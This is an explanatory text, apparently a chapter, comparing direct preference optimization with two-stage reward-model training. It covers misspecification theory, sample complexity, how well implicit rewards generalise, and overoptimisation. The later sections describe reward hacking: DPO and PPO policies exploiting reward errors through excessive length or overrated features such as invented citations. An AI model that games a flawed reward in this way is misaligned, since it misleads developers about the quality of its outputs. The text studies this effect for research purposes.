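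Suppose the policy network always gives C an implicit reward exactly halfway between those of A and B. The policy then can't favour both A and B over C. Comparisons between A and B split evenly, so DPO fits them best by giving A and B the same implicit reward, which C must then share. Training therefore leaves the policy unchanged, and it still gives the bad reply, C, a third of the time.

Two-stage training does better with the same policy network. The reward model doesn't have the quirk, so it learns that A and B score 12 more than C. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the policy's average score, which here means answering A nearly every time, because that makes C unlikely. Shi and colleagues cap how far apart the policy can push A and B. At the cap, the policy answers A 87 percent of the time and C 12 percent.

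The two methods penalize different errors. A policy that favours A this strongly has a higher implicit reward for C than for B, which contradicts almost every comparison between B and C. DPO's loss penalizes these contradictions, and the penalty outweighs the gain from fitting the comparisons between A and C better. The second stage of two-stage training evaluates only the responses that the policy generates, and this policy hardly ever generates B.

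If the reward model is adequate, two-stage training finds the best policy that the network can represent, as measured by the true reward. DPO trains the same network, so its policy can be equally good but not better.

Fresh data don't necessarily help DPO. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to comparisons of new responses that the current policy generates during training. Shi and colleagues assume these comparisons reflect people's true preferences, and prove that online DPO still ends at the reference model in the example, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the two-stage objective. The scheme changes how often each pair appears, but A and B remain tied, and B and C still contradict each other as soon as the policy leans towards A.

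Now suppose the reward model has the quirk and the policy doesn't. The best-fitting scores are the same for all three replies, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy at the reference model. DPO finds the optimal policy.

| Network with the quirk | Chance of the bad reply, DPO | Chance of the bad reply, two-stage | Reward after penalty, DPO | Reward after penalty, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
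| Neither | about 0 | about 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Policy only | 33% | 12% | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Reward model only | about 0 | 33% | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 33% | 33% | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The tie in the last row holds whenever the two networks can represent exactly the same set of rewards. DPO and the reward model then minimise the same loss over the same set, so they learn the same reward. That reward is the implicit reward of the DPO policy, so the second stage recovers the same policy.

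In this situation online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and two-stage training. If A has a true reward of 24, B of 12 and C of 0, and both networks have the quirk, the other two methods answer A about 59 percent of the time and earn 15.6 after the penalty. Online DPO answers A 87 percent of the time and earns 20.3. As its policy shifts towards A, most of the new comparisons involve A, and comparisons between B and C, which the network can't order correctly, nearly disappear from the data. The advantage depends on people judging the new responses, and a developer who paid for those judgments could also use them to refit the reward model.

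If the two networks are limited in different ways, either method can win, even when one network can represent everything the other can and more. In one of the paper's examples, A and B have a true reward of 1 and C has 0, but the reward model can express only one fixed reward, which ranks A above C and C above B. Two-stage training against this wrong reward earns 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO, because favouring A happens to reduce the share of C. In another example, the richer reward model leads to the worse policy, but by only about five millionths of a point. These examples prove that no general ranking exists, but not how often each outcome occurs or how large the difference usually is.

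### Why a low loss can mislead

When both networks are misspecified, Shi and colleagues compare the two methods by the quality of the reward each one learns. Two-stage training gives the best available policy for the reward model's scores, and DPO gives the best policy for its own implicit reward. The better reward generally leads to the better policy, although the example of the fixed opinion shows that rewards have to be judged by the policies they produce.

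Training loss is an unreliable guide to that quality. On ten preference pairs, a model that orders every pair correctly by a margin of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.644. A model that orders nine pairs correctly by a margin of 3 and the tenth wrongly by a margin of 1 has a much lower average loss, 0.175. With unlimited data, a network that can represent the true reward avoids this problem, because the true reward has both the lowest loss and the correct order. A misspecified network may still order responses wrongly at its lowest loss. In the example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, the policy with the lowest DPO loss gives C more probability than B, although people almost always prefer B.

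The same warning applies to reward models, which minimise the same loss. In DPO, however, the policy itself serves as the reward model, so any error in how it ranks responses is also an error in how often it gives them. A developer can at least check a separate reward model before optimising against it.

The loss also does not weight errors by their effect on the policy. Suppose the learned gap between two responses is 1 when the true gap is 0, and between two others it is 4 when the true gap is 3. Each error distorts the odds between its two responses by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. But the first changes the predicted chance of a choice from 50 to 73 percent and the second only from 95 to 98 percent, so the first adds about seven times as much to the average loss. Shi and colleagues show that, to get a good policy, training should minimize the squared error in the gaps, measured on pairs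 of responses from the policy that the reward will produce. The pairs in a fixed dataset come from some other policy, which is one reason to collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

### Tests on a small language model

The researchers tested the four cases on GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about the safety of answers, and used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. For an adequate reward model, they used the true reward in two-stage training. For a weak one, they trained a copy of GPT-2-large on safety preferences, updating only its last block of layers and the output that produces the score. For a weak policy, they froze the first half of its layers. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

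The outcomes matched the theory. Two-stage training beat online DPO with the weak policy and the true reward, while online DPO won with the weak reward model and the full policy. Two-stage training also did worse when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being too weak. When neither was weakened, two-stage training still pulled ahead as they scaled the reward up from 0.4 to 1 to 4. They expected this because online DPO's loss approximates the shared objective well only while rewards are small or the implicit reward is already close to the true one.

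These tests show that the theory describes real networks when its assumptions hold, but the researchers built those assumptions into the experiments. They trained DPO on choice probabilities taken directly from the true reward, which nobody has in practice, and they chose which network to weaken. They also replaced PPO with a regression on score gaps to make training more stable. A developer therefore can't tell from the results whether an ordinary reward model is closer to the weak one or to the perfect one.

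Shi and colleagues also point to the original evidence for DPO, which comes from outside their own tests. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could beat PPO, but their reward model started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes over the data. Shi and colleagues consider this reward model relatively weak, which would make DPO's win a case where the reward model was misspecified.

### Why the policy has the harder target

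The theory so far treats the two kinds of misspecification equally, but in language there is a reason to expect the policy to be the misspecified one. A reward model only has to score a complete response, whereas a policy has to spread the effect of that score over every token, including those it writes before the outcome is clear.

The optimal policy has an exact form for each token. Write $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Then

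$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{q^*(y_t)/\beta},$$

where $q^*$ is a value for each possible next token, given everything before it. For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the finished response. For any earlier token, it is an average over the ways in which the reference model might continue:

$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\big],$$

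where $s$ is the token that comes next. The value of an opening word therefore depends on both the reward and the reference model's habits.

Suppose a customer's parcel is late, and people want the reply to apologise and care about nothing else. A reply with an apology has a reward of 2, any other reply has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$. The reference model opens with "We" or "Your" equally often. It goes on to apologise 60 percent of the time after "We" and 10 percent of the time after "Your". The value of "We" is $\log(0.6e^2 + 0.4) = 1.58$, and the value of "Your" is $\log(0.1e^2 + 0.9) = 0.49$. The optimal policy therefore opens with "We" about 75 percent of the time.

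The preferences in this example depend only on whether the response apologises. A reward model just has to detect an apology, whereas the policy has to encode, at every word, how likely each choice is to lead to one. The policy's target also changes with the reference model. If the reference model apologised equally often after both openings, the optimal policy would be no more likely than the reference model to open with "We", although the reward would be unchanged.

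Two-stage training must also reach the harder target, a policy with these probabilities, but it doesn't have to learn that target from human comparisons. Once a reward model can recognise an apology, the policy can write as many replies as the developer's computers allow and learn from their scores which openings lead to an apology. DPO has to learn this from the preference pairs.

Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why developers can get acceptable results from a small reward model but not from a small policy. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained a policy of 175 billion parameters against a reward model of 6 billion. But Shi and colleagues also list a reward model this small as a possible source of misspecification.

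### With a limited number of comparisons

A harder target should also take more data to learn. Shi and colleagues make this precise in the second half of their analysis, for a case in which neither network is misspecified and both have the same size. Each token has $d$ numerical features, and both the reward and the policy are built from weighted sums of them. The true reward depends on only $k$ of the first token's features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. They measure error as the average squared difference between the learned and the true reward gap over the $n$ training pairs.

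With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$ for a reward model trained with at most $k$ non-zero weights, and in proportion to $d/n$ for DPO. If 50 of 1,000 features matter and $k = 50$, then $k \log d$ is about 345. Ignoring the constants in the two formulas, DPO therefore needs nearly three times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

The value function causes the difference. If the reward depends on 50 features, a reward model has to learn 50 weights. The policy's target for the first token also includes the value of what may follow, which in this construction depends on all 1,000 features. The reward model gets this part from the features of the second token, but the policy can't, because the probabilities of the possible second tokens must add up to 1, so anything that affects them all equally cancels out. The policy has to learn this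 part from the comparisons, through the weights for the first token.

How much this matters depends on how few features a real reward uses. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that a reward model on top of frozen features used between 4.2 and 7.5 percent of them, a range that includes the illustration's 5 percent. The advantage disappears when $k \log d$ reaches $d$, which for 1,000 features means using about 14 percent of them.

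The construction is very specialized. Every response has exactly two tokens, and in every training pair the second token repeats the first. The researchers fix the second token's weights at their correct values, leaving only the first token's weights to be learned, and they design the features so that the reward is simple but the value function is not. They expect the intuition to carry over to longer responses, but the theorem does not extend to them. In a simpler model of the same kind, where the policy chooses a whole response at once, DPO and reward learning need the same number of comparisons.

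The result also depends on an impractical way of fitting the reward model, since finding the best 50 of 1,000 features exactly may mean searching more than $10^{84}$ combinations. For a method that runs efficiently, the error is only guaranteed to shrink like $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. With a million comparisons, and again ignoring constants, that is 0.019, compared with 0.001 for DPO and 0.0003 for the exact search. The efficient method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that it beats DPO.

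The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ also doesn't apply to small datasets, because it needs at least about $d^2$ comparisons. According to Liu and colleagues, the number of features in a model's internal representation, $d$, is 1,280 for GPT-2-large and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The proof would therefore need at least about 1.6 million comparisons for the first model and 67 million for the second. Few preference datasets come near the larger figure.

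In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cite the analysis as motivation for a method that starts from a learned reward. They caution that the strongest separations in the analysis rest on stylised constructions, and they rely only on the weaker lesson that a reward can sometimes be easier to learn than a policy.

Experiments on GPT-2-large directly support the weaker lesson. Shi and colleagues trained one copy with DPO and another as a reward model on the same 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, labeled for either the better or the safer answer. Both kinds of model ordered at least 85 percent of their training pairs correctly. With fewer pairs, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. These datasets are far smaller than those the theorem covers, so the experiments are evidence about small datasets and do not test the formula.

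An earlier analysis, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), reaches a more mixed conclusion. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, the upper bound on the error from limited data is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for two-stage training and $d_P/n$ for DPO, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the dimensions of the reward model and the policy, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. If both dimensions are 1,000, DPO has the smaller bound once there are more than 1,000 comparisons. If the policy has 1,000 dimensions and the reward model only 50, two-stage training has the smaller bound until about 20,000 comparisons. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method is better. The DPO bound also grows as $\beta$ shrinks, which is a disadvantage when a developer wants the preferences to change the policy a lot.

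Nika and colleagues also considered a reward model that can't represent the true reward. Two-stage training then has an extra error from the distance between the true reward and the closest one the model can represent. DPO instead has an extra error from the distance between the optimal policy and the closest policy it can reach. In both analyses, the choice therefore depends on whether the reward is simpler than the policy. If it isn't, the 2024 bounds tend to favour DPO once data are plentiful.

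### Judging and generating

Two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then trains a policy against it, often gives a better model than direct preference optimization, despite a general argument that a reward model should never help. The argument is that all the information about people's preferences is in the comparisons. A reward model summarizes them, so it can lose information but not add any, and the responses that a policy writes during reinforcement learning contain no new human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and ask why two-stage training often does better anyway.

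They first prove that the two methods arrive at the same solution, however many comparisons there are, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy network can represent the solution. Shi and colleagues later extended this result to their other cases.

Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction by using Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. Their reward model had the same starting point and preference data as the policy, and the same architecture apart from its final layer. To avoid comparing two different algorithms, they used the DPO loss for both methods. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new preference pair. The two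 methods also had the same number of training steps and other settings, and the researchers put considerable effort into tuning ordinary DPO. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results.

Across datasets of different sizes, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of ordinary DPO. A round of the two-stage procedure also improved a model that DPO had already trained, without additional human judgments. A second pass of DPO over the original data, run as a control, didn't do as well.

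The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the two-stage version barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that the extra text, which contains no new information, helps by making optimisation easier. The second round still helped when all the summaries came from a single model, so better use of comparisons from many sources doesn't seem to explain the gain. Keeping the policy close to the reference model couldn't be the whole explanation, because both versions had the same mechanism for that. The separate reward model did predict held-out preferences better than the reward implicit in a policy.

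The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a response is often easier than generating one. Computer scientists widely believe that, for many problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding it. The paper gives the example of a maze. A model can judge routes by learning only that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is better than anything else, but to produce a route it has to learn which direction is best at every point.

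This doesn't yet explain the gap, because the two networks had the same size and could represent the same functions. We also have to assume that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, which is a common assumption but not guaranteed to hold. If it does, a reward model learns a fairly simple reward that fits the comparisons. The second stage is then limited to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. The reward that DPO learns is in effect the token-by-token value function described earlier, so it is as complicated as the policy.

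If the explanation is right, the advantage should shrink when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks. In the first, the model had to summarise each post in two words. With so few tokens there is little to plan, and the best policy can be read almost directly from the reward. The two-stage round improved DPO's win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. In the second, the preferences came from ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how closely it matches the words of a human-written one, in the same order. A network can judge by this measure only if it has stored the human summaries, and then it could write them out. The two-stage round gave no improvement, while another pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

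Another experiment tested whether judging summaries is a simple task. When reward models picked the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

This is good evidence, but it has gaps. The two special tasks differed from the main one not only in difficulty but also in their labels, which came from GPT-4o or a formula instead of people. The hypothesis also implies that the advantage should vanish with enough data, but the researchers saw no sign of that as the dataset grew. They reply that the available data may be far from enough, which is possible but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A misspecified policy network would also produce a gap that more data doesn't close. Finally, their two-stage version used the DPO loss on pairs that a reward model had labelled, so the results show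 the value of a separate reward model but not how PPO would have performed.

### What this means for language

In these theorems, the conditions that favour DPO are a reward that the reward model can't represent and a best policy that the policy network can represent. None of the theorems' conditions matches the claim that DPO suits tasks with a reward that is hard to define.

That combination is unlikely when a developer builds both from the same pretrained model, which is common practice. It becomes more likely if the reward model is much smaller than the policy, if it was trained only briefly, or if only a few of its layers were trained. In those cases a developer could also improve the reward model, so DPO's advantage may be that it takes fewer resources.

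For subjective writing, the more important unknown is whether judging is simpler than generating. A company's cheerful tone is probably easy to recognise, so a reward model should need fewer comparisons than DPO. Judging a short story may require much of the knowledge needed to write one, which would weaken the statistical case for a separate reward model. Length also matters. For product names or slogans, the experiment with two-word summaries suggests that DPO performs almost as well as two-stage training. In a long document, the value of an early sentence depends on what might follow it, and Swamy and colleagues expect two-stage training to have a larger advantage on tasks that require more planning.

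No theorem can establish which network is misspecified for a particular task, because the true reward is unknown. However, a developer can train a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs and compare how well they predict held-out preferences. If a larger reward model predicts these no better than a small one, the reward model's size is probably not limiting its accuracy.

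## Experiments on the reward that each method learns

Researchers have run this comparison on language models of up to eight billion parameters, starting the reward model and the DPO policy from copies of the same model. For each held-out pair, the reward model picks the response with the higher score, and the policy picks the one with the higher implicit reward. Accuracy is the percentage of picks that match the label, so guessing gives 50 percent. The comparison uses no reinforcement learning, so a gap in accuracy comes from the reward each method learned, not from the difficulty of running PPO.

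The networks in such a test are almost identical, but they compute the reward differently. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden representation. A reward model multiplies the representation of the finished response by one set of weights to get a score. The implicit reward uses the representation at every position, because it sums the log-ratios of all the tokens.

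### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison. They used three open models that already followed instructions and six preference datasets covering chat, summaries and question answering. They trained each method on one of three datasets at a time (UltraFeedback, Arena or HH-RLHF), then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from the other five. To give DPO a fair chance, they tuned each method's training settings separately, by its accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives average accuracy over the three training datasets.

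| Starting model | Same dataset, reward model | Same dataset, implicit reward | Other datasets, reward model | Other datasets, implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

On familiar data the methods tied, with the reward model winning 52 percent of the comparisons. On unfamiliar data the reward model won more than 90 percent, with an average lead of about 3 percentage points and a largest lead of 7.

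Two further tests on Gemma-2B changed one thing at a time. In one, the researchers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the prompts but used new responses from a different model. The reward model did better in both, but there were exceptions elsewhere. After training on Arena, a dataset of chats, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the reward model on two other chat datasets. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the implicit reward scored 73.6 percent and the reward model 62.0. After training on either of the other two datasets, the reward model scored higher on those questions.

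Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. They trained six models, with one to eight billion parameters, on either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Both methods ordered more than 99 percent of their training pairs correctly. The researchers then tested them on two kinds of unfamiliar data. For the first, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chat responses or translate them into French or Spanish, which changes the words but not the meaning. For the second, they used data on a different subject.

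| Training pairs | Test pairs | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse than the reward model when the wording changed, but as well or better when the subject changed. After training on chat, its advantage on maths and code came from two of the three test sets, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Their result on maths also disagrees with that of Lin and colleagues, whose reward model did better on reasoning after training on UltraFeedback. It is therefore too broad to conclude that implicit rewards generalise worse, because the evidence is much stronger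 for new wording than for new subjects.

The two papers also report different results on familiar chat, where Lin and colleagues found almost no gap and Razin and colleagues found one of 10 points. The most likely reason is that Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues. When a network is trained on few phrasings, even held-out pairs from the same dataset will contain new ones. This explanation fits the tests on GPT-2-large, in which the separate reward model did better when pairs were scarce.

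### Why the wording matters

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by working out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of a response that is not in the pair. To keep the mathematics simple, they hold the hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer. For a reward model, the change in the score of a new response $y$ is then

$$\Delta r(y) = \eta\, w\, \big\langle h_y,\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l}\big\rangle,$$

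where $h$ is the representation of a prompt and its response, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w$ is the pair's weight as in the DPO gradient, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. The words of the response don't appear in the formula. Representations largely encode meaning, so if a training pair prefers "yes" to "no", the score of "certainly" rises too.

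DPO's implicit reward changes differently. Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers and people prefer "yes" to "no". The DPO gradient raises the policy's raw score for "yes", lowers the one for "no" by the same amount, and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The table shows the result once the score for "yes" has risen by 2 and the score for "no" has fallen by 2, with $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
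|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.874 | 0.78 |
| certainly | 0.30 | 0.089 | −1.22 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.008 | −3.22 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0.030 | −1.22 |

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so when "yes" gains probability, "certainly" and "nope" lose it in equal proportion. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-token responses and fixed representations. On pairs of answers that never appeared in training, the implicit reward is exactly 50 percent accurate, while a reward model can rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad.

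When responses are longer, the result can be worse than a tie. The effect of a training pair then depends on every combination of a token in the new response with a token in the old one. Matching tokens move the new response's reward in the right direction, but different tokens can move it in the wrong direction, particularly when each would be plausible in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Training can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response and raise the reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

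This reversal appeared in a controlled experiment whose prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". They trained four small models on 80 prompts, and both methods learned to rank the original responses perfectly. They then tested reworded responses, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope". The reward models ranked all of these correctly. The implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time, so they almost always scored the disagreeing response higher.

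The mechanism is strongest in this experiment because the training data contained only eight phrases. On the paraphrased UltraFeedback responses, where the training text was much more varied, the implicit reward was still right 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for the reward model.

### Other explanations for the gap

A competing explanation is that judging is easier than generating, and a DPO policy's judgment might suffer because it has to do both. But Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank well without generating well. It can give every correct answer an implicit reward higher by $\beta$ than every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a million attempts, the policy can rank every pair correctly and still succeed fewer than three times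 in a million.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes through networks of ten points, the implicit reward from direct preference optimization (DPO) identified the valid route in 99.3 percent of test pairs, compared with 98.0 percent for the reward model. The DPO policy that defines this implicit reward generated no valid routes.

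This weakens Swamy and colleagues' claim that the difference between judging and generating explains why their separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better. But Razin and colleagues accept that the same difference may explain why two-stage training often produces a better policy. Their proof also concerns what an implicit reward can represent, not how many comparisons it needs to learn it, and their experiment covers one artificial task.

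The researchers ruled out two simpler causes on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. An implicit reward uses representations from the middle of a response, where the meaning is still incomplete, but a reward model that averaged over all positions kept its advantage on reworded text. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap, and neither did changing the learning rate or $\beta$. A different kind of reward model, which asks the language model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, also handled rewording better than the implicit reward. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probability of its own tokens.

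### Tasks with many good answers

These results suggest that DPO is less suitable for tasks where quality is hard to define. People can write a tactful refusal or a good opening paragraph in many ways, and a set of preference pairs contains very few of them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, which lists weak generalisation among DPO's drawbacks, gives nearly the opposite advice to OpenAI's. It recommends DPO for well-defined tasks with clear preferences and for developers with limited resources, and two-stage training for open-ended tasks.

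The handicap may be small when people care about the wording itself. OpenAI's fictional company wanted exclamation marks, emojis and friendly phrases, and a method that attaches reward to particular tokens is well suited to learning those. The handicap would be larger if people preferred well-built arguments. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues tested the two kinds of preference separately.

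*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes a writing category. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, picked the preferred text in 56.0 percent of the writing pairs. Separate reward models of seven or eight billion parameters scored between 60.6 and 67.7 percent. The models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method, but the gap is in the same direction as in the controlled experiments.

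### Exploiting the implicit reward

Stiennon and colleagues saw summaries get worse when they optimised too hard against a reward model, an effect called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed reward model in place of the human labellers. They trained a second reward model on the first model's labels, optimised against the second and tracked the score from the first.

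DPO is also vulnerable to reward errors, even though it has no separate reward model. A DPO policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, so *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats that reward as a flawed stand-in for human preferences, just like a separate reward model. If the implicit reward overrates a kind of response, the policy already produces too much of it.

Length is the best-documented case. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on two human-labelled datasets. People slightly preferred longer responses. The chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue dataset, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarisation dataset. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as the chosen or rejected responses, and the answers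 grew longer as $\beta$ fell.

The researchers then measured how closely the implicit reward followed response length. The relation was weak or absent on the dataset's responses, but on the DPO policy's own answers, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in the implicit reward. A test on held-out pairs from the dataset would have missed the bias, because it appeared only in text unlike the training data.

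Their remedy subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the shared objective. The usual derivation then gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the margin. At the start of training, the pair's weight is then 0.269 instead of 0.5, because the loss attributes part of the preference to length. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.731.

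The penalised models' answers stayed much closer in length to those of the fine-tuned model they started from. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen responses in the datasets. Among models whose answers had the same average length, those with the penalty had win rates close to 20 percent higher on dialogue and 15 percent higher on summaries. On dialogue, plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass over the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The penalised version improved steadily for two passes. GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, so some of plain DPO's early success may have come from this bias. A developer has to know about a bias to write a penalty for it, which is easy for length but hard for something like empty enthusiasm.

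Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that the problem extends beyond length. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$. SLiC is a similar method that stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart once the margin between them reaches a set size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. With a small $\beta$, it usually peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data.

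The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reward models also described these curves:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data and $R$, which stood for the true reward in the original work, is here the win rate. It peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and falls beyond that. A simple parabola in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the hump.

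IPO overoptimised less than the other two methods, in line with its theory, and at 6.9 billion parameters its performance declined little or not at all. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, relied most heavily on length, and its performance declined almost at once. Adding the length penalty to a 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the balance between win rate and distance from the reference model, but performance still declined, perhaps more steeply.

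The researchers trace the problem to how little the pairs constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second answers, with each preferred once. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever those two answers are equally probable, whether the policy splits its responses between them or almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Training starts at the reference model and need not end at such an extreme, but the loss alone doesn't rule it out. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

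A separate reward model is just as unconstrained as DPO on answers that nobody has compared. In two-stage training, though, the policy generates those answers as it learns, so the KL penalty applies to them and a developer can read them and collect new labels. With plain DPO, a developer has to generate answers from intermediate versions of the model and have them judged to see the decline in quality.

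Later methods target length in other ways. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) separates the effect of length from the rest of the preference and reports answers 10 to 40 percent shorter with better performance. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and LIFT-DPO, which writes length limits into the prompts and marks any response that exceeds them as rejected. But according to *Reward Bias Substitution*, correcting one bias shifts optimisation pressure to other biases. That would explain why the length penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation in the summarisation experiments.

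### From accuracy to a better model

A more accurate reward doesn't guarantee a better policy. In the 2024 summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues compared how accurately each policy picked the preferred summary with the win rate of the summaries it wrote. They found little or no relation for DPO and SLiC. For IPO they found a weak one, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss didn't predict the win rate either.

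A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs of answers counts errors only as often as they occur in those pairs, but training against the model can make the errors it rewards more common. Suppose a reward model always gives its highest scores to answers with a confident but invented citation, and 4 percent of a model's answers contain one. In a test on random pairs of answers, about 8 percent of pairs would include such an answer, so the flaw could lower accuracy by at most about 8 points. But if a developer samples 25 answers and trains the model towards the one with the highest score, that answer will contain an invented citation 64 percent of the time. Another reward model with lower accuracy but without this flaw could be better to train against.

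The size of the score differences matters as well as their order, but accuracy measures only the order. Razin and colleagues found that reward models separate responses by wider margins than implicit rewards do, relative to the overall spread of scores. Earlier work had shown that wide margins make reinforcement learning easier.

Lin and colleagues also compared the two rewards in training. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO, had it write eight responses to each of a set of new prompts, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as preference data for another round of DPO. One version scored the responses with the separate reward model, and the other with the implicit reward of the first DPO policy. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, with a correction for length. The starting model won 5.9 percent of comparisons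 and the first DPO policy 10.1 percent. After two more rounds, the win rate was 13.9 percent with the reward model and 11.1 percent with the implicit reward. In this case the more accurate reward led to the better model, though the experiment covered only one small model.

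## Experiments that train the same model with both methods

Held-out pairs test how well each method ranks answers. To see which method produces the better model, researchers train the same starting model both ways and compare the outputs. DPO won the first such comparisons in 2023, and PPO won most of those published in 2024. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that much of PPO's advantage came from the data, because DPO does far better when trained on the model's own recent answers.

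### The original experiments of 2023

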